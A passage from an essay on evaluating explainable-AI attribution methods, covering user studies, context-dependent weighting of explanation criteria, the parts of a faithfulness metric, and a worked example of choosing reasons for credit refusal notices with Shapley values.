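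A high score shows that the explanation contains the answer, but a person may not be able to find it. If a method scrambled the pixels of every heatmap in the same way, a flexible enough agent could learn to read the result from many examples, while a person would see noise. The agent also doesn't get tired, skip the explanation or trust a confident recommendation too much. Chen and colleagues leave out these human tendencies and the design of the interface, and they recommend SimEvals only for choosing what to test on people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also concludes that simulations can't yet replace participants, and it suggests building models of human thinking into the simulations.

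### Is the method at fault, or the study?

A defender of attribution methods can reply that human studies are small and expensive, and that a bad interface may make a good explanation fail. The objection about size is strong. In the ImageNet study by Nguyen and colleagues, about 32 people used each method and individual accuracy varied by about 8 percentage points, so the margin of error on the difference between Grad-CAM and no heatmap is about 4 points either way. The study rules out a large benefit on that mix of images, but it could easily have missed a benefit of 3 points.

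Cost is a weaker excuse for not running user studies, at least with lay people. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at $50. Designing the study and building the interface take more time and skill, but both teams have released their materials for reuse. Professionals are much harder to recruit, as the two fraud experiments show.

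The design of a study affects its result. The model's score lowered the same three analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the first fraud experiment and raised it by nearly 6 in the second. Researchers also disagree about what a fair interface is. Kim and colleagues simplified the most complicated explanations so that lay people could follow them. Colin and colleagues object to such changes, because complexity is part of what makes an explanation good or bad. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE hid information that some of the tested networks rely on, and that it asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably.

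Researchers can separate some of these causes with controls. Comparing real explanations with ones that ignore the model shows whether people benefit from the model's reasoning or only from having something extra to look at. Simulated users help locate a failure. If a well-trained simulated user can't answer the question, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. If the simulated user succeeds but people fail, the likely causes are the display, their training or a lack of attention.

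A faithful attribution vector could therefore be useless on one screen and helpful on another. In interviews after the second experiment, the fraud analysts suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen, so that they could find the relevant details without scanning the whole transaction. If the new screen used the same attributions, their scores on every automatic metric would not change, even if the analysts became faster.

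## How the purpose of an explanation changes the scale

People want explanations for different reasons, so a quality that helps one person can hinder another. An auditor checking a lending model for discrimination needs to see every feature it uses, while someone trying out a new investment app may prefer a short summary. Benchmark designers can account for this by changing the weight of each score or the metrics themselves. Changing the weights is much easier but doesn't always work.

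### Twelve criteria and six uses

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people which qualities matter for which purpose. They collected 12 criteria for a good explanation from earlier papers, along with six usage contexts, or reasons for wanting an explanation: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting how it behaves, learning about a subject, and auditing.

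The survey covered 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 end users. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and rated every criterion from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) in each context. Two experts who had no experience building models skipped the first context. The end users were online workers who owned financial assets. After short exercises that taught them the definitions, they rated the criteria for an investment app in the other five contexts.

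Faithfulness had the highest average rating in both groups, 4.30 among experts and 4.38 among end users. Ratings for several other criteria depended much more on the context. The table shows the experts' ratings for five of the 12 criteria. Completeness here means how much of the model's reasoning an explanation covers, not whether the attributions add up to a total. Interactivity means that users can ask follow-up questions.

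| Purpose | Faithfulness | Completeness | Compactness | Interactivity | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.94 |
| Assessing its capabilities | 4.09 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.20 |
| Making a decision | 4.14 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 4.29 | 3.97 |
| Adjusting its behaviour | 4.26 | 3.80 | 3.31 | 4.31 | 3.63 |
| Learning about a subject | 4.20 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.86 | 4.14 |
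| Auditing | 4.54 | 4.37 | 3.03 | 3.89 | 3.49 |

Completeness was nearly as important as faithfulness for auditing but came second to last for assessing capabilities. One participant commented that, for that purpose, leaving out some details could help newcomers. Interactivity was the experts' top criterion for making decisions but only ninth for improving a model. One expert explained that a specialist can investigate the model without it.

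Two other criteria, showing how certain the model is and being open about the explanation's own limits, were rated highly in most contexts. Most benchmarks measure neither. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty.

These ratings are opinions about what would help, which can differ from what does. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred the explanation that was less useful for spotting the AI's errors. The survey's samples were also small, the experts came through personal contacts, and the end users considered only one app. The survey is decent evidence that priorities change with the purpose, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

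### Turning ratings into weights

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would score a method on every criterion, multiply each score by the rating for the intended context, and add up the results.

Suppose method A's explanations cover nearly everything the model uses but are long, while method B's are short but leave a lot out. The criterion scores below are invented, and the weights are the experts' ratings.

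| | Completeness score | Compactness score | Total for auditing (weights 4.37 and 3.03) | Total for assessing capabilities (weights 3.23 and 4.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.5 | **5.45** | 4.91 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.91 | **5.22** |

Method A's total for auditing, for instance, is 0.9 × 4.37 + 0.5 × 3.03 = 5.45. Method A is better for auditing, but B is better for assessing capabilities.

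But this reversal depends on whose ratings the evaluator uses. For assessing capabilities, end users rated completeness 3.69 and compactness 3.12, which would put A ahead by 4.88 to 4.65. With their ratings, A would also win for auditing, so the winner would not change. The survey found no significant difference in how the two groups' priorities shifted between contexts, but with about 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed one.

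The numbering of the survey answers can also change which method wins. Suppose method C scores 0.6 on completeness and 0.95 on compactness. With the experts' weights for auditing, C beats A by 5.50 to 5.45. If the survey had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, every weight would be 1 lower, and A would beat C by 4.05 to 3.95. People who rate one criterion 4 and another 2 consider the first more important, but not necessarily twice as important.

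Adding up the scores also lets a method's strengths make up for any weakness. The experts' 12 weights for auditing add up to 42.55, of which faithfulness contributes 4.54, or 11%. A method with no faithfulness could therefore get 89% of the maximum by scoring perfectly on the other 11 criteria. It would be unsuitable for an audit, and the same experts had rated faithfulness as the most important criterion for auditing. A benchmark could prevent this by requiring a minimum faithfulness score before the other scores count, although someone would have to choose the minimum.

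Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also assumes evaluators can score every criterion. Evaluators need to test comprehensibility and actionability with people, and the results may not apply to a different group of users.

### Three choices inside a faithfulness metric

Weights can only work if each criterion means the same thing in every context, which is doubtful for faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric into three parts:

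- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model.
- The assessment rule determines what counts as a good result in each comparison.
- The aggregation combines the results into one score.

The table shows two familiar metrics in this form.

| | Infidelity | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The input against copies with various amounts subtracted from its features | The input against one copy without the selected features |
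| Assessment rule | The attributions should predict the change in output, and the penalty is the squared error | The output should fall, and a larger fall is better |
| Aggregation | The mean over all the copies | None needed, since there is only one comparison |

Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle any of these choices, so an evaluator has to justify them by the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues also consider whether researchers hold rival ideas of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. They conclude that the metrics share one idea, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but specify it differently.

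Shanklin and colleagues base this diagnosis on eight metrics that all test a model by its outputs. Their framework excludes ROAR, because that method retrains the model, and metrics that examine a model's internal computation. It isn't surprising that the remaining metrics share a basic idea of accuracy. Researchers who think a faithful explanation must describe the model's actual mechanism, as many who study circuits do, may disagree about what accuracy means. Shanklin and colleagues sensibly limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied.

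### Choosing reasons for a refusal of credit

American credit law is a good test of whether a real purpose can settle these choices. A lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons, usually in a short written notice. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Their method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference in score among the factors and lists those with the largest shares.

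Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this works badly. The model predicts the risk of default in log-odds, so a higher score counts against the applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent applications for other credit add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

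| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | **4** |
| High utilisation | 2 | **4** |
| Late payments | **3** | 3 |
| Recent applications | **2.5** | 2.5 |

Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the score more than correcting either listed one. If the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

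If an applicant corrects both reasons listed on a notice, the result depends on the combined effect of the two changes, so listing the factors with the largest individual effects isn't always better.

| Reasons on the notice | How the lender chose them | Fall in score if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and recent applications | Largest Shapley values | 5.5 |
| Short credit history and high utilisation | Largest individual effects | 4 |
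| High utilisation and late payments | Largest combined effect | 7 |

The pair with the largest individual effects does worst because correcting either reason removes the whole joint effect, so correcting the other removes no more of it. The most useful notice also depends on how far the applicant is from approval. If the score is 3.5 above the limit, reducing utilisation alone is enough, but correcting either reason on the Shapley notice alone is not. If the score is 5 above the limit, no single correction is enough. The applicant would be approved after correcting both reasons on the Shapley notice, but not after correcting the two with the largest individual effects.

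Shanklin and colleagues add that if either of two factors alone were enough to trigger a penalty, as in the Cough OR Fever model, a ranking by individual effects would credit neither.

In the credit example, a notice with four reasons would list every factor, so the conflict would not arise. The choice of method matters when a model has more unfavourable factors than the notice can list.

### What law and purpose settle

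*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the notice rules, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe factors they actually scored, and to include every principal reason. The explanation must therefore be faithful. Lenders also can't choose reasons for their plausibility, because they must disclose a factor like the age of a car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit.

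The notice doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A metric like infidelity, which scores the size of each attribution, therefore tests numbers that the applicant may never see. The lender also chooses how many reasons to give, although the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

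There is less agreement on the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval limit, because a notice should explain why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, but the researchers illustrate it with a much stronger one, set at the 75th percentile of each feature in the favourable direction.

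The purpose of the notice supports using a reference point near the passing score, but the law doesn't require it. The CFPB gives two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants. The invented scores below, where higher is better, show how the two methods can lead to different reasons.

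| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Credit utilisation | 15 | 28 | 32 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on payment history and 13 behind on utilisation, so utilisation ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 25 and 17 points, so payment history ranks first. A lender could use either comparison.

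Neither the law nor the purpose of the explanation determines how to treat joint effects. Splitting them, as Shapley values do, avoids counting the same 4 points twice. This makes sense if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility. Individual effects are more useful to applicants who want to fix a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, and they don't try to justify the assessment rule or the aggregation.

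Congress also intended the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders give their reasons. A regulator with that aim may want to know whether a model used a protected characteristic at all, even if it was only the seventh-largest factor. A ranking designed to help applicants improve their score could leave that characteristic out. So even one type of notice has purposes that call for different metrics.

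### Measuring once and reweighting

A supporter of a universal benchmark could accept all of this and still want a single set of measurements. The benchmark would test each method once and publish every score, and users would weight the scores to suit their purpose. This works at least for methods A and B, since one set of scores was enough to rank them for both auditing and assessing capabilities.

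It can also handle competing definitions of faithfulness, as long as the benchmark records them separately. In the four-feature model where infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different explanation first, someone who needs sufficiency could give it all the weight, a choice that a single faithfulness score would hide.

Reweighting fails when the purpose requires a comparison that the benchmark doesn't include. For example, the benchmark might score explanations of the cough-and-fever model using the healthy reference, while the chest clinic needs the cough-only reference.

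| Explanation | Deletion, healthy reference | Insertion, healthy reference | Deletion, cough-only reference | Insertion, cough-only reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough first | **30** | **33.3** | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| Fever first | 33.3 | 30 | **36.7** | **63.3** |

A better explanation has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. With the healthy reference, the explanation that ranks Cough first scores better on both metrics, so it also scores better under any positive weights the clinic could choose. It scores worse on both with the reference the clinic needs, so no reweighting of the published scores can give the clinic the right answer.

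The benchmark could add the clinic's reference to its list, and a few well-chosen references might cover many common uses. Credit notices are harder to anticipate because a suitable reference depends on the lender's approval limit, which can vary between lenders and over time. The lender also chooses how to group features into factors and how many reasons to list. Storing the model's output for every combination of removed features would preserve more options, but with 20 features that would take over a million outputs per applicant, and a new reference would require a new set.

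Weights also can't capture a difference in what people want to know. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts rated faithfulness nearly the same for improving a model (4.61) as for auditing one (4.54), so it would count about equally in both rankings. But a developer might want to predict how the output responds to a small change in one feature, while an auditor might want to know whether the decision would stay the same if several features were removed at once. These questions need different comparisons, even if both people consider faithfulness essential.

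A benchmark for one common purpose could serve many people without being universal. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, interviewed 36 people, mainly in manufacturing and related industries, and reviewed the literature. They found that most explanation methods focus on data scientists who are evaluating a model. Other uses, which existing methods serve least, would still need their own tests.

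### Replacing explanation with verification

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think better evaluation would not be enough. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they argue that the field should stop using post-hoc explanations to earn end users' trust in complex models. They exclude debugging from this criticism and accept that the same tools can help developers.

Their main practical argument is that an accurate account of a complex model is too complicated for most users, while an account simple enough to understand omits or misrepresents what the model does. This trade-off is real, but its severity depends on the question. A user who cannot follow a neural network's full calculation may still understand an accurate statement that lower utilisation would have led to approval.

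Afroogh and colleagues also present a formal paradox about the many explanation methods that approximate a complex model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matches the original completely and faithfully, they argue, the original was never a black box and needs no explanation. If the match is incomplete, users need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

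The argument works only if an explanation has to be complete before anyone can rely on it. The attribution vector (50, 40) accurately divides the cough-and-fever model's 90 points by a stated rule, even though it doesn't reproduce the model. An evaluator can check the division by running the original model, without building a third one. The paradox is a fair warning against treating an approximation as the model itself, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are useless.

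Afroogh and colleagues would replace post-hoc explanation with four lines of work. Experts in each field would test and certify a system's outputs, and researchers would study what makes knowledge produced by AI valid. Designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users, because no single approach can suit everyone. Developers would keep studying the inside of models, but without presenting their findings as explanations of the world.

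Certification is the most developed alternative to explanation in their argument. They compare it with paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical trials showed that it was effective. Evidence that a system works would probably serve many users better than a heatmap. People in industry disagree about whether such evidence is enough. Some of Decker and colleagues' interviewees said certifiers need only test performance, for example on hidden data, while others expected certifiers to require developers to understand their models in depth.

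When a lender refuses credit, certifying that its model predicts defaults accurately would not be enough. The applicant still wouldn't know which factors led to the refusal, or whether one of them was a reporting error, and the lender would still owe the applicant the principal reasons.

Two other papers propose milder changes. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a 2026 position paper, blames unclear problem definitions and vague evaluation goals, and offers researchers a checklist. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* recommends building neural networks that are interpretable from the start, partly because post-hoc methods often give conflicting explanations.

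An interpretable network would remove much of the uncertainty about what a model computes, but someone would still have to choose which facts to report. In the credit example, every effect is known exactly (4 for the joint factors, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for recent applications), but the lender still has to decide which two reasons to put on the notice.
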